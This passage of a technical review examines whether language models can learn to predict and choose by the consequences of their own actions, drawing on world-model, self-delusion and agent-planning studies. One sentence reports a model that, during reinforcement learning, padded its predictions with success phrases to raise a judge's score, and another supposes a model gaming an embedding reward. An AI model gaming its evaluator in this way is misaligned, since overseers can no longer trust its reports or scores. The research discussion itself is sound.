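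Where the context doesn't help, Ortega and colleagues propose two kinds of training signal. For observations, the model predicts what the world will do next and receives a loss based on what happens. This is factual teaching, which works like ordinary next-token training. Actions need counterfactual teaching:

1. The model gives its probabilities for the expert's next action.
2. A program draws an action from those probabilities, and this action goes into the history.
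3. The expert, who knows Θ, reveals what they would have done at that point.
4. The loss depends on the probability that the model gave to the expert's action, whatever action the program drew.

The history now contains actions that the model chose without knowing Θ, so the model learns that those actions carry no information about Θ. But an expert has to be present throughout. A fixed set of recordings can't replace the expert, because once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to a recording that contains the model's action doesn't help either, because Θ may have been different there. Ortega and colleagues stress that this would be true even if the data contained every possible sequence. Pretraining uses recordings, and teacher forcing keeps the model's own choices out of the history.

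Another remedy is to train a model on its own attempts. Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings never changed, but the other five varied from game to game, and only the experts knew them. The transformer learned that the lock opened once an expert had finished with the switches, and it expected the same of its own guesses. Douglas and colleagues then trained it further on its own games, with failures labelled as such. It learned to expect failure, and the gap between its expectations and the truth, measured as a divergence between probabilities, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

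They also describe a mistake about the future. In a game of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Suppose a model has learned from the games of players who choose at random, and someone asks it to play like a winner. Random players win a quarter of the time when they start with a diamond and half the time when they start with a heart, so only a third of winners started with a diamond. The model therefore usually starts with a heart. But if it started with a diamond, it would go on to play two more, because every winner who started that way did. It would then always win, so its forecast of a one-in-four chance after a diamond, which is correct for random players, is too low for its own play.

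Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. They prove that repeatedly retraining such a model on the games it wins converges to optimal play. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, so both problems should be most severe in pretraining.

### What a reader can learn about acting

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) generalises the difference between seeing and doing, arguing that language models learn P(Y | X) from fixed text, while an agent needs P(Y | do(X)). It favours world models, which take the present state and an action as separate inputs and predict the next state, but acknowledges that a world model trained only on passive data can also learn spurious correlations. In the box example, a network that receives the opened box as a separate input labelled "action" and trains on the expert's records will still predict a prize every time.

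*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the strongest reply, which is that a passive learner can read about interventions. The results in a scientific paper come from experiments even if the reader didn't run them, and text is full of experiments, debugging sessions and mistakes. A model might learn from these how to find out what causes what, and then do so itself when it gets the chance.

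To test this, they trained a network to imitate an expert in a small artificial world of five linked variables, A to E. The links changed in every episode. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what else changed, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. In the training episodes, D never had any effect on E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, the main influence on E ran through D, and the network had to run its own experiments.

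It earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy significantly more often than simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. So it had learned to use a causal link that was absent from its training. In a version with ten variables, of which five mattered in any episode, it also learned to experiment on the right five when given new combinations.

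Lampinen and colleagues then tried Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had only been pretrained. The task described objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these properties determined the reward, and Chinchilla could change an object's features to find out which. The prompt contained four worked examples covering two of the properties, and the test used the third. Chinchilla generalised to the third property when the examples included explanations and reasoning, but not otherwise. The researchers had selected examples that worked well on the first two properties, so the result shows what a passive learner can do with a good prompt more than what it usually does.

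These results don't contradict the prize-or-frog argument. In the world of five variables, the expert experiments in a set order regardless of the hidden links, so these actions reveal no private knowledge. When the expert later acts on the results, the results are in the record. It is as though the records showed people peeking under the lid of a box before deciding whether to open it. A model could learn from them to peek, and it would then know as much as they did. But it can't learn where the prize is this time from an expert who never looks.

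Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge similar limits in their work. Their causal structures are small and contain no loops, and they still consider confounding a serious challenge. They expect models with active training to develop more robust strategies.

Text also describes many people who guess wrong. After "he had no idea, so he opened the left one", a well-trained model should put the chance of a prize at about a half. Pretraining can therefore teach the model the right probability, but the model can apply it to its own choice only if it treats that choice as a guess.

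### Do current models treat their own output as evidence?

Some experiments resemble the slot machines quite closely. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a history of random choices among ten options and repeated the last choice up to 100 times. The model with 2 billion weights picked the most frequent option 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The model with 27 billion did so only 14% of the time, though it settled too early on the best option it had tried so far. Schmied and colleagues attribute the copying to supervised pretraining. Self-delusion would produce this copying, but so would a tendency to continue repetitive patterns.

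Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether models are more confident in an answer when they can see that they gave it. They asked models to choose between two options for a city's latitude, then asked for a final answer with the first one either visible or hidden. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the model received no advice, it never changed its answer. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence, even though the model had produced everything in that answer itself.

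That looks like the Maxwell case, except that the effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. If Gemma were treating its own words like any other text, another model's answer should have had at least as much effect. A habit of sticking to what one has said fits the result better, and people who write text have that habit too.

*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports a more extreme result from a game with hidden information. One language model was right in only 1 of the 62 captures it made with high stated confidence. This could happen if making the capture caused the model's confidence, but also if the model was overconfident before it moved.

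Mistakes can spread in a similar way. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted errors into their earlier answers. They scored each new step separately, so an old error didn't make the next step wrong. Even so, the more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true even of models with more than 200 billion weights that were almost perfect when the history was correct. The hidden common cause here may be the writer's competence, since in ordinary text a writer who has made many mistakes will usually make more.

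Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the models less prone to continue the context, or that they worked out each turn without referring to earlier ones. But Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks in *Contextual Drag* and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. Neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking removed the effect.

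Training after pretraining can reverse the influence of an earlier answer. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted "Yes" or "No" as a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured the change in its answer to another question about chess. In three base models, "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for 63%, 74% and 93% of question pairs, compared with 44%, 52% and 48% in their instruction-tuned versions. In another tuned model, a different system prompt raised the figure from 12% to 81%. In the main experiment, Armstrong asked the models to play a random adult answering a survey. This is partly the novelist's situation, because the first answer helps determine who the adult is, so being influenced by it isn't necessarily a mistake.

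A model could avoid self-delusion if it had something like the brain's copy of its own commands. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found part of such a mechanism. They had five assistants read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each was least uncertain about the next token when reading its own answers. They then tracked OLMo-3 32B through training and found no such difference in the base model. The difference appeared with supervised fine-tuning, at first only in the assistant's turns, and later stages of training extended it.

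Llama 3.1 70B could also report when researchers had written the beginning of its answer, by comparing the text with a topic it had selected and stored before it began to write. When the researchers replaced the stored topic with one that matched the inserted text, the model mostly stopped detecting the insertion. This resembles the brain's comparison, but the model seems to make it only when it is about to report whether it wrote the text. The brain also uses its copy to discount sensations that it caused. Llama's predictions of the next word become more certain when it reads its own text, but this is different from giving that text less weight as evidence about the world.

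## Can a model trained on text predict what actions will bring about?

A log of a terminal session contains the commands a person typed and the output the computer printed. To predict the whole log token by token, a model has to predict each command and then, given that command, the output. Predicting the output means predicting the result of an action, although the action is someone else's. Next-token training can therefore include practice at action-conditional prediction, and how much a model learns from it depends on the text.

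### Two predictions in one transcript

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets this out formally. Let h be the history up to now, a the next action and o the observation that follows it:

P(a, o | h) = P(a | h) × P(o | h, a)

The first factor is a policy, which gives the probability of each action, and the second is a world model. A language model's loss on the transcript splits in the same way:

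loss = −log q(a | h) − log q(o | h, a)

A single network can learn both factors from this one objective, as long as the transcript includes the actions.

A predictor that is never given the actions learns an average over their outcomes. Suppose a folder contains one file, and 80% of users list the contents while 20% delete the file and then list the contents. A predictor given only the computer's replies should assign the file's name a probability of 80%. That is correct on average across users, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what deleting the file would do. A predictor that is also given the commands can predict the file's name when the user only lists the contents, and an empty list when the user deletes the file first. As Zhu puts it, passive predictors implicitly average over the behaviour in their data, which limits their use for planning and control.

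The second factor still concerns other people's actions, so it can mislead a model about its own actions, as in the example of the expert and the two boxes.

The order of the text matters too. In "The file was gone because she had deleted it", the result comes first, so the model has to predict the action from it. This is P(a | h, o), which engineers call inverse dynamics. It is useful for explaining what happened, but a model that has learned it well may be less good at predicting results from actions.

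Zhu warns that a model can predict plausible sequences without having accurately learned how actions change what happens next. In particular, standard pretraining doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions, and researchers have now measured how reliable predictions are in both cases.

### Chores, experiments and shopping

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as simulators of five text environments: a set of household chores (ALFWorld), a simple science laboratory (SciWorld), a text adventure game (TextWorld), an online shop where an agent searches for and buys something (WebShop), and a set of programs to which the agent sends requests (StableToolBench). Given the history and the agent's latest action, the model had to write the environment's reply and say whether the task was complete. An answer counted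 as correct only if it matched the real one exactly.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The last column is for a model with 7 billion weights that the researchers trained on recorded actions and the replies they received.

| Environment | GPT-5, no examples | GPT-5, three examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on transitions |
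|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 35.1 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | 13.1 | 49.4 | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 9.2 | 44.3 | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 46.1 | 65.9 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

General models could already predict many results without any training on these environments, and their low scores probably understate this ability. Three examples raised GPT-5's score on SciWorld from 13% to 49%. Three examples can't teach a model much about how a laboratory works, but they can show it how the program words its replies. Tens of thousands of recorded games also teach a model the exact wording, so the near-perfect scores in the last column don't reflect only new knowledge about consequences.

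The researchers also gave the model a full description of the starting state in ALFWorld and SciWorld, including what was inside closed cupboards. The scores there measure how well a model can predict the result of an action when it has a description of the situation. In the other three environments, it had to infer or guess any missing information. For example, one StableToolBench request asked for the identification codes of Japanese banks. The real reply listed codes such as ACSRJPJ1XXX, while the world model produced codes such as 01234567. It had learned that this request returns a list of banks with codes, but not the codes themselves.

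None of these results measures the effect of pretraining alone. GPT-5 and Claude had a great deal of later training, and Qwen2.5-7B, which started as a base model, was trained on 40,000 to 160,000 examples from each environment before it got its scores. In the three rule-governed environments, accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 recorded games, and a model with 1.5 billion weights did nearly as well as larger ones. Accuracy took up to about 70,000 games to level off in WebShop and was still improving at 160,000 examples in StableToolBench. This speed suggests that the base model had already learned something useful from pretraining, but measuring how much would require a comparison with an untrained network given the same games.

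When Li and colleagues changed the layouts in ALFWorld or introduced new types of room, agents still succeeded about as often in the simulation as in the real environment, so the trained models had not simply memorised particular rooms.

### Errors over many steps

A model that predicts one step correctly may still go wrong over ten, because errors can accumulate. If an error were equally likely at every step and always mattered, 79% accuracy in WebShop would leave only 19% of seven-step purchases free of errors. At ALFWorld's 99.9%, about 94% of runs would be correct after 50 steps.

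Li and colleagues let agents carry out whole tasks inside the world model and then replayed their actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agents' success rate when working in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means actions chosen in the world model succeeded as often as actions chosen in the real environment.

Averaged over seven agents, the ratio for the Qwen world model was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.91 in SciWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop. These ratios are far better than the simple calculation suggests, presumably because many errors don't affect the task, such as a wrongly predicted price for a shirt the agent was never going to buy.

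Most of the model's errors in WebShop came from the search results, which it had to make up without data on the shop's stock. It could predict what happens when a shopper clicks on a size or a colour. When the researchers started each simulation with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

These replays are also better evidence of action-conditional prediction than the single-step scores. Each recorded game contains only one action at each point, so a model could get some predictions right without relying much on the action. In the simulation, seven agents made different choices in the same games, and the model had to predict a result for each that would also occur in the real game.

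### Whose actions were in the data

GPT-4o played all the training games in the main experiment. Agents of similar or greater ability usually got good ratios, but the much weaker GPT-4o-mini often didn't. In WebShop, it succeeded 6.0% of the time in the real environment, and its actions from the simulation succeeded only 1.0% of the time. Li and colleagues explain that weaker agents take actions that have little to do with the task, which leads to situations that don't occur in a competent player's games.

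They tested this explanation in SciWorld by training two world models on 4,000 games each, one using only games played by GPT-4o and the other using 1,000 games by each of four agents. For agents whose games were in neither set, the average ratio was 0.83 with the first model and 0.91 with the second.

All of this gain came from GPT-4o-mini, which rose from 0.49 to 0.81. The average for the other three agents was 0.94 with both models, since one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeds, so its improvement amounts to about eight more successful games out of roughly 200. The result fits the idea that a world model needs training on bad moves as well as good ones, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages.

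### Training a general simulator

Alibaba's Qwen team tried to build one world model for many computer environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven domains: tool calls through MCP (a standard interface), web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop operating systems. For the last three, the model reads and writes a text description of the screen.

Training had three stages:

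1. Continued pretraining used more than 10 million recorded interactions, together with texts on subjects such as law and medicine. The agent's actions were part of the input, and the model learned to predict the environment's replies by ordinary next-token prediction.
2. Supervised fine-tuning used 7,094 examples in which the model reasons about an action before it predicts the reply.
3. In reinforcement learning, another language model compared each prediction with the real reply and scored it. Programs checked some predictions for correctness as well.

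The first stage trains only the second factor of the transcript, since the model isn't asked to predict the actions. The team also had to keep the model from ignoring the actions. When a phone or browser was slow to respond, the recording showed an action followed by an unchanged screen. The team removed these steps because they would teach the model to copy the previous screen whatever the agent did. It also gave little weight to replies that mostly repeated the request.

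To compare the result with general models, the team collected 2,170 real interactions by five leading agents. A language model scored each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness, and the team converted the average to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion weights | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8 |
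| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35 billion weights | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion weights | 47.7 |

The team measured the effect of its training against two general Qwen3.5 models. The smaller one gained 8.7 points and the larger one 4.0. A lead of less than half a point over GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much, especially as GPT-5.4 had no such specialised training. General models from late 2026 may well score higher than any of these.

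The scoring also gives some credit for plausibility. A prediction of what a file contains has to be exactly right if the agent created the file earlier in the session. But a prediction about software already on the machine only has to be believable, because the model can't know which version is installed. This is a fair way to grade a simulator, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that the model knows hidden facts than that it knows how environments respond. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five dimensions throughout reinforcement learning, and no model scored above 38 on web search, where the reply depends on what is on the internet.

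In one experiment, researchers took a model with only general training and gave it reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone. Its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0, but its scores also rose from 52.0 to 63.5 in software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 in search and from 53.5 to 58.5 in tool calls. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes this to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. But terminal sessions can't teach a model what a search engine will return, and the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so at least some of the improvement probably came from the model learning to apply knowledge it already had.

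### Comparing meanings instead of words

Next-token training penalises a correct prediction that uses the wrong words. If the real reply is "You see a mug and a fork", a model gets a poor score for "There is a fork and a mug here". *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), by Yu, Peng and colleagues, uses a different comparison. The agent first acts in the environment, and the researchers record what happens. The model then reads the history and one of the recorded actions, reasons about it and writes down the state it expects. A separate embedding model, E, turns the predicted and actual states into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The reward is:

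1 if 1 − cos(E(predicted), E(actual)) < threshold, and otherwise 0

The cosine, cos, is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. For structured replies from other programs, the researchers instead measured how much the words overlapped, because one wrong field can matter a great deal but barely changes the embedding.

The share of correct predictions by this measure rose from 17% to 76% on ALFWorld. It rose from 19% to 74% on τ²-Bench, where the model handles customer-service requests and has to predict what customers and programs will reply. A model might learn to get high scores from the embedding model without making better predictions, so two people also judged 400 predictions. They didn't know which version of the model had written each prediction, and they accepted it only if it contained everything that mattered for the task. Accuracy by this stricter standard rose from 11%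 to 67% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% on τ²-Bench.

When asked what an agent would find after going to a countertop, the model predicted a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The countertop actually held butter knives, forks, a spoon, a mug, bottles and a few other things. The model had learned what kitchen counters tend to hold, which was not enough to predict exactly what was on this one.

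The researchers then measured how often the models completed tasks. They used Qwen2.5-7B for ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B for τ²-Bench:

| Further training | ALFWorld success (%) | τ²-Bench success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Rewarded only for correct format | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Predicting results, by next-token training | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Predicting results, by reinforcement learning | 32.6 | 38.8 |
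| Rewarded for completing tasks | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Predicting results by reinforcement learning, then rewarded for completing tasks | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Learning to predict the results of actions made the models better at tasks even though nobody rewarded them for completing any. The format-only control used the same data and amount of training, so mere exposure to the environment doesn't explain the gain. But on ALFWorld, practicing the tasks directly helped far more than practicing prediction.

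In the third row, next-token training on the same recordings surprisingly made both models worse at the tasks. The ALFWorld model also lost ten points on a test of general knowledge, so the training may have damaged other abilities it needed. Li and colleagues did get excellent predictions from next-token training on transitions, so good predictions evidently aren't enough to make a model a good agent. Yu and colleagues found that their better-performing models made fewer invalid or wasteful moves, which a model could achieve by comparing predicted results before it acts or by acquiring better habits.

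### When the model can't see the state

In the examples of the bank codes, the shop's stock and the countertop, the model had learned roughly what the action does but lacked a fact about the current state of the world that the result depended on. More training on how environments behave can't supply a fact about this particular environment.

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in office software and customer databases. A company may have millions of files, too many to fit in one prompt, and a summary may leave out the one record that matters. Trying the action in the real system is unsafe because it might delete something. The paper's simulator uses read-only queries to look up information in the real system before it predicts. It can also run short programs to work out exactly what a document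 would look like after an edit.

Choosing each read based on the last can take far fewer reads than choosing them all in advance. Suppose that a customer's record names an account, the account names a policy and the policy names an exception, with ten possibilities at each of the three steps. A simulator that reads one item before choosing the next needs at most four reads to find the exception. One that has to decide in advance what to read needs nearly 900 for a 90% chance of being right, because there are 1,000 possible paths. In general, the number of reads grows linearly with the length of the chain for the first simulator and exponentially for the second.

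In the experiments, an agent planned its actions using the simulated results. Its success rate across the three benchmarks averaged 40 percentage points higher with this simulator than with one that predicted everything from a single prompt. The advantage over a model specially trained on transitions was 12 points in the settings where that comparison was possible. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulator and one attempt per task, success on a set of retail tasks rose from 10% to 67%. On office tasks that involved three applications, it rose only from 6% to 13%.

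The prompted version and the version that looked things up used the same language model weights, so the large difference in their results suggests that general models contain much more information about the effects of actions than single-prompt tests reveal. But some of the gain came from the programs, because with them the model didn't have to reproduce long documents.

### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robots

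Ordinary video contains no record of actions. It may show a hand lifting a cup, but not the commands that the brain sent to the muscles. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on more than 1 million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and had the model predict an internal summary of each missing part instead of its pixels, so that it didn't need to get details like every leaf on a tree right.

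At this stage the model was already good at anticipation in the passive sense. On a test of predicting what people working in kitchens will do next, it scored 39.7 on a measure of how often the right action is among five guesses, 44% better than the previous best. But it had no input for an action, so no one could use it to predict what would happen if a robot moved its arm to the left.

The researchers then froze this model and trained a new network with 300 million weights on top of it. It receives the frames so far, the position of a robot's arm and the robot's next action, and predicts the summary of the next frame. It needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings, or about one hour for every 16,000 hours of passive video. Using its predictions, robot arms in two other laboratories could pick up and place objects that were new to them. The researchers collected no data in those laboratories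 and gave the robots no rewards.

This is the clearest case of a model learning most of what it needs for action-conditional prediction from passive prediction. A million hours of video had apparently taught the model how objects look and move, so it only had to learn how a particular arm's commands affect that movement. The small amount of robot data was still necessary, because the first model could not use actions, however much it knew about objects. A small amount may be enough only for simple tasks. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the same kind of frozen video model but trains predictors with billions of weights on large collections of recordings from several types of robot.

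Language models have one advantage over the video model because text can name actions. A model trained on "she pulled the lever and the gate opened" can accept "pull the lever" as input without a new network. This may be why general models do as well as they do in environments they have never practised in.

### What ordinary text lacks

Action-conditional prediction needs data in which actions are separate from observations. Researchers use transcripts with labels that show which words are the agent's action and which are the environment's response. Some ordinary text, such as terminal logs, chess games, recipes and bug reports, comes close to this, but most prose does not. From "The shop moved and its sales rose", a reader can't tell whether the owner chose to move or had to, or whether the move affected sales. Writers also leave out steps that readers can fill in, and often give the result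 before the action.

The data also has to cover actions people rarely take. Pretraining weights each result by how often it appears. Suppose one user in 10,000 types a particular dangerous command at some point in a terminal session, and a model gives the computer's actual reply a probability of only one half. This error adds 1 bit to the loss each time the command appears, but only 0.0001 bits when averaged over all sessions. The same error about a command that 80% of users type would add 0.8 bits on average. Yet for someone deciding whether to type the dangerous command, its result may matter most.

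People write about disasters, so text covers some rare actions better than a log of everyday behaviour would. It covers pointless actions much less well, because few people would bother to record what happens when someone tries to put a fridge in a mug. An inexperienced agent tries such things constantly. Yu and colleagues found that 43% of the untrained ALFWorld model's actions were invalid in the situation where it tried them. These attempts were not automatically good training data, since leaving in too many of the easy cases made training collapse and reduced the model's task success to 3%.

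Finally, a model needs feedback when a prediction fails. Pretraining provides this for the action in the text, but not for other actions the person could have taken. A model might wrongly predict that a command is harmless, and no text would correct it unless somebody had typed the command and recorded what happened. Training on the model's own actions can provide the missing feedback, as long as the results come from the real environment. Feedback from a judge is riskier. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that during reinforcement learning, its model began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions because they raised the judge's score.

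Terminals offer an easy way to test how well a base model has learned to predict the results of actions from text alone. Researchers could give the model the full state of a small computer and a few examples of the format, then change only the next command, using some common commands and some that people rarely type. They could run each command on the real computer to get the correct output. If the model's accuracy fell sharply on the rare commands even when their results followed from simple rules, it would have learned what usually follows people's actions better than it had learned how the computer works.

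## What does choosing by predicted results require, and does later training supply it?

A model that could predict the output of every command on a computer would still need a way to decide which command to type. Deciding by comparing predicted results is selection, the last of the four conditions for foresight. Pretraining doesn't reward selection. If current models select, the ability comes from imitating people who do, from programs built around the model, or from later training.

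### Reminding or escalating

Selection has four steps:

1. Propose several actions.
2. Predict the results of each.
3. Put a value on those results.
4. Take the action with the highest value.

If U(o) is what an outcome o is worth, the value of an action a in a situation s is

V(a) = sum over outcomes of P(o | s, do(a)) × U(o) − cost of a

Suppose an assistant needs an answer from a supplier who has ignored an email. It can send a reminder, or it can escalate by writing to the supplier's manager. A reminder gets a reply with probability 0.5 and an escalation with probability 0.7. A reply is worth 10, and escalating costs 3 in goodwill:

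V(remind) = 0.5 × 10 = 5

V(escalate) = 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4

A system that chooses by these values always sends the reminder. A well-calibrated model trained to predict the records of an office where people escalate 80% of the time gives escalation a probability of 0.8. A program that samples from the model therefore escalates 80% of the time, for an average value of 4.2. The model may also predict very well which messages get replies, because the records contain the replies, but its training never used those predictions to decide which message to send.

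If escalation starts working 90% of the time, its value rises to 6 and the chooser switches to it. The copier still escalates 80% of the time. It now averages 5.8, so close to the chooser's 6 that anyone who looked only at results might credit the copier with good judgement.

A better test is to tell a system about the new odds, without showing it anyone acting on them, and see whether its behaviour changes before it has any experience of them. This also picks out a third kind of system, which stores how well each action has paid in the past:

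| | Old odds | Just after hearing of the new odds | After long experience of the new odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the office | Escalates 80% of the time | Escalates 80% of the time | Escalates 80% of the time |
| Stores what has paid | Reminds | Reminds | Escalates |
| Chooses by predicted results | Reminds | Escalates | Escalates |

This is a relative of outcome devaluation, but it changes what an action leads to instead of what the result is worth.

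Varying the odds gradually makes the test more precise. If p is the probability that an escalation gets a reply, a chooser should switch when 10p − 3 = 5, which is at p = 0.8. If a reply is worth 20, it should switch at 0.65. If a model instead follows a rule of thumb, such as escalating whenever that usually works, there is no reason to expect its threshold to move in this way.

People also respond to odds, so a model that predicts what sensible people do will switch because they would. Ruling out this explanation would require training records from people who escalate 80% of the time whatever the odds.

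Selection also needs predictions accurate enough to rank the actions correctly. With the original odds, a system that overestimates the chance of a reply to an escalation by more than 0.1 makes the wrong choice. If it also underestimates the chance of a reply to a reminder, errors of just over 0.05 in each estimate are enough to cause the wrong choice. Overestimating both chances by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

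### Programs that do the choosing

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, a web agent that follows the four steps. Trying every option on a real website is risky because some actions, such as submitting an order, can't be undone. WebDreamer instead has one language model propose several clicks or entries and another describe how each would change the page. GPT-4o then scores each imagined result 1 if it would complete the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong. A program averages each action's scores over several simulations and carries out the action with the highest average.

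The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on three sets of web tasks:

| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting directly | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o predicting | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B predicting | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer, the same small model trained on web actions | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

Only the predictor changes between the last three rows. On two of the three sets, WebDreamer with a weak predictor did slightly worse than acting directly. Training that predictor on 3.1 million web actions restored most of the gain. The improvement therefore depended on the quality of the predictions, not only on the extra computation. All these models are old, and their success rates are low by current standards.

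A prediction can also help an agent that has nothing to compare it with. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, built an agent that proposes up to eight actions, predicts what it would observe after each, and gives each a cost C from 0 to 100. It turns the costs into weights and passes them to a final step, which picks an action or writes a new one:

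weight of an action = exp(−C/λ) ÷ the sum of exp(−C/λ) over all proposed actions

With the model Gemma 4, the agent completed 65.7% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 20.1% for ReAct, a standard method in which the model reasons and then takes a single action. Comparing alternatives appears to account for only a small part of that gap. When Lu and colleagues allowed only one proposal per step, the agent still completed 60.4%, or seven fewer tasks out of 134. With one proposal, the agent can't compare alternatives, but it can predict that the action will go badly and do something else. A memory of earlier attempts added about nine points.

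Other settings give comparison a larger role. The number λ sets how strongly costs affect the weights. At the usual setting of 10, two actions with costs of 10 and 40 get weights of 95% and 5%. At 50, they get 65% and 35%. Raising λ to 50 lowered success on ALFWorld to 53.7%, so when the agent had several options, it did worse if the weights gave less indication of which was best. On a set of science tasks, the same change made hardly any difference, and with a smaller model the agent did slightly worse than ReAct on these tasks.

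Lu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the agent can lose at each step compared with the best possible action:

loss ≤ selection gap + coverage gap + 2ε + λ log N

The coverage gap is positive if no proposal was as good as the best action. The largest error in the costs is ε, and N is the number of proposals. The selection gap measures how much worse the final action is than the weighted proposals. The formula is useful mainly as a list of what can go wrong, since the last term alone is about 21 on a scale of 100 when λ is 10 and there are eight proposals.

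In *WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026), a model designs molecules and must write down the properties it expects of each one before a program evaluates it. The program evaluates every molecule the model proposes, so the model doesn't use its predictions to choose which ones to test. With the same budget of 3,000 evaluations, the best molecule scored 4.33 on average when the model made predictions and 4.07 when it did not. Li, Ran and colleagues think that having to predict leads the model to propose better molecules. In a simpler version with a different model, predicting made no clear difference.

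### Choosing the most flattering mistake

Other people's actions make it much harder to choose by predicted results. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent consider up to ten sets of orders. A language model predicted the board after each set, and the agent played the set with the best predicted board.

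When the model was given the other players' orders, the agent gained more territory as it considered more options. With ten options, it did nearly as well as an agent that used the game's actual rules to work out each result. Players normally know only their own orders, and when the model was given only the agent's orders, considering more options kept raising the predicted gain but added almost no territory.

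When estimates are uncertain, picking the option with the highest estimate tends to favour options that have been overestimated. Suppose ten options are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking option will seem about 1.5 better than it is. With 100 options, it will seem about 2.5 better. The more options a system compares, the more likely it is to choose one because of an error in its favour.

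Another reason is specific to games and markets. To predict the board, the model has to guess the other players' orders, and its guess may differ for each option. Ni and colleagues found cases in which changing the agent's orders made no difference to the real board. The larger of their two specially trained models predicted a difference in 60% of these cases, compared with 29% when it was given the other players' orders. So such an agent's choice between moves may partly reflect different guesses about its opponents. A fair comparison changes only the action and its consequences.

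### How reinforcement learning changes the objective

In these agents, a program or a fixed series of prompts organises the comparison. Reinforcement learning could in principle train the model to make the comparison without being told to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the basic idea as using rewards to note which actions are favourable in each state. For a language model, let π(y) be the probability that it writes the response y, and let R(y) be the reward for it. Training tries to increase the average reward:

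J = sum over responses of π(y) × R(y)

The text is no longer fixed in advance. In the earlier example of texts that begin with A or B, a model rewarded for making the whole text predictable would get more reward by always writing B. If the reward comes at the end of a long task, it also depends on how the model's early steps changed the situation it faced later. The objective is therefore no longer consequence-blind, because the reward depends on the effects of the model's outputs.

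The basic method samples responses from the model and adjusts its weights in this direction:

average over sampled responses of R(y) × ∇ log π(y)

The symbol ∇ means the direction in which the weights would have to change to make log π(y) rise fastest. Each sampled response gets a push in proportion to its reward. Li, Ran and colleagues use a common variant, group relative policy optimisation, which samples several attempts at the same task and gives attempt i an advantage:

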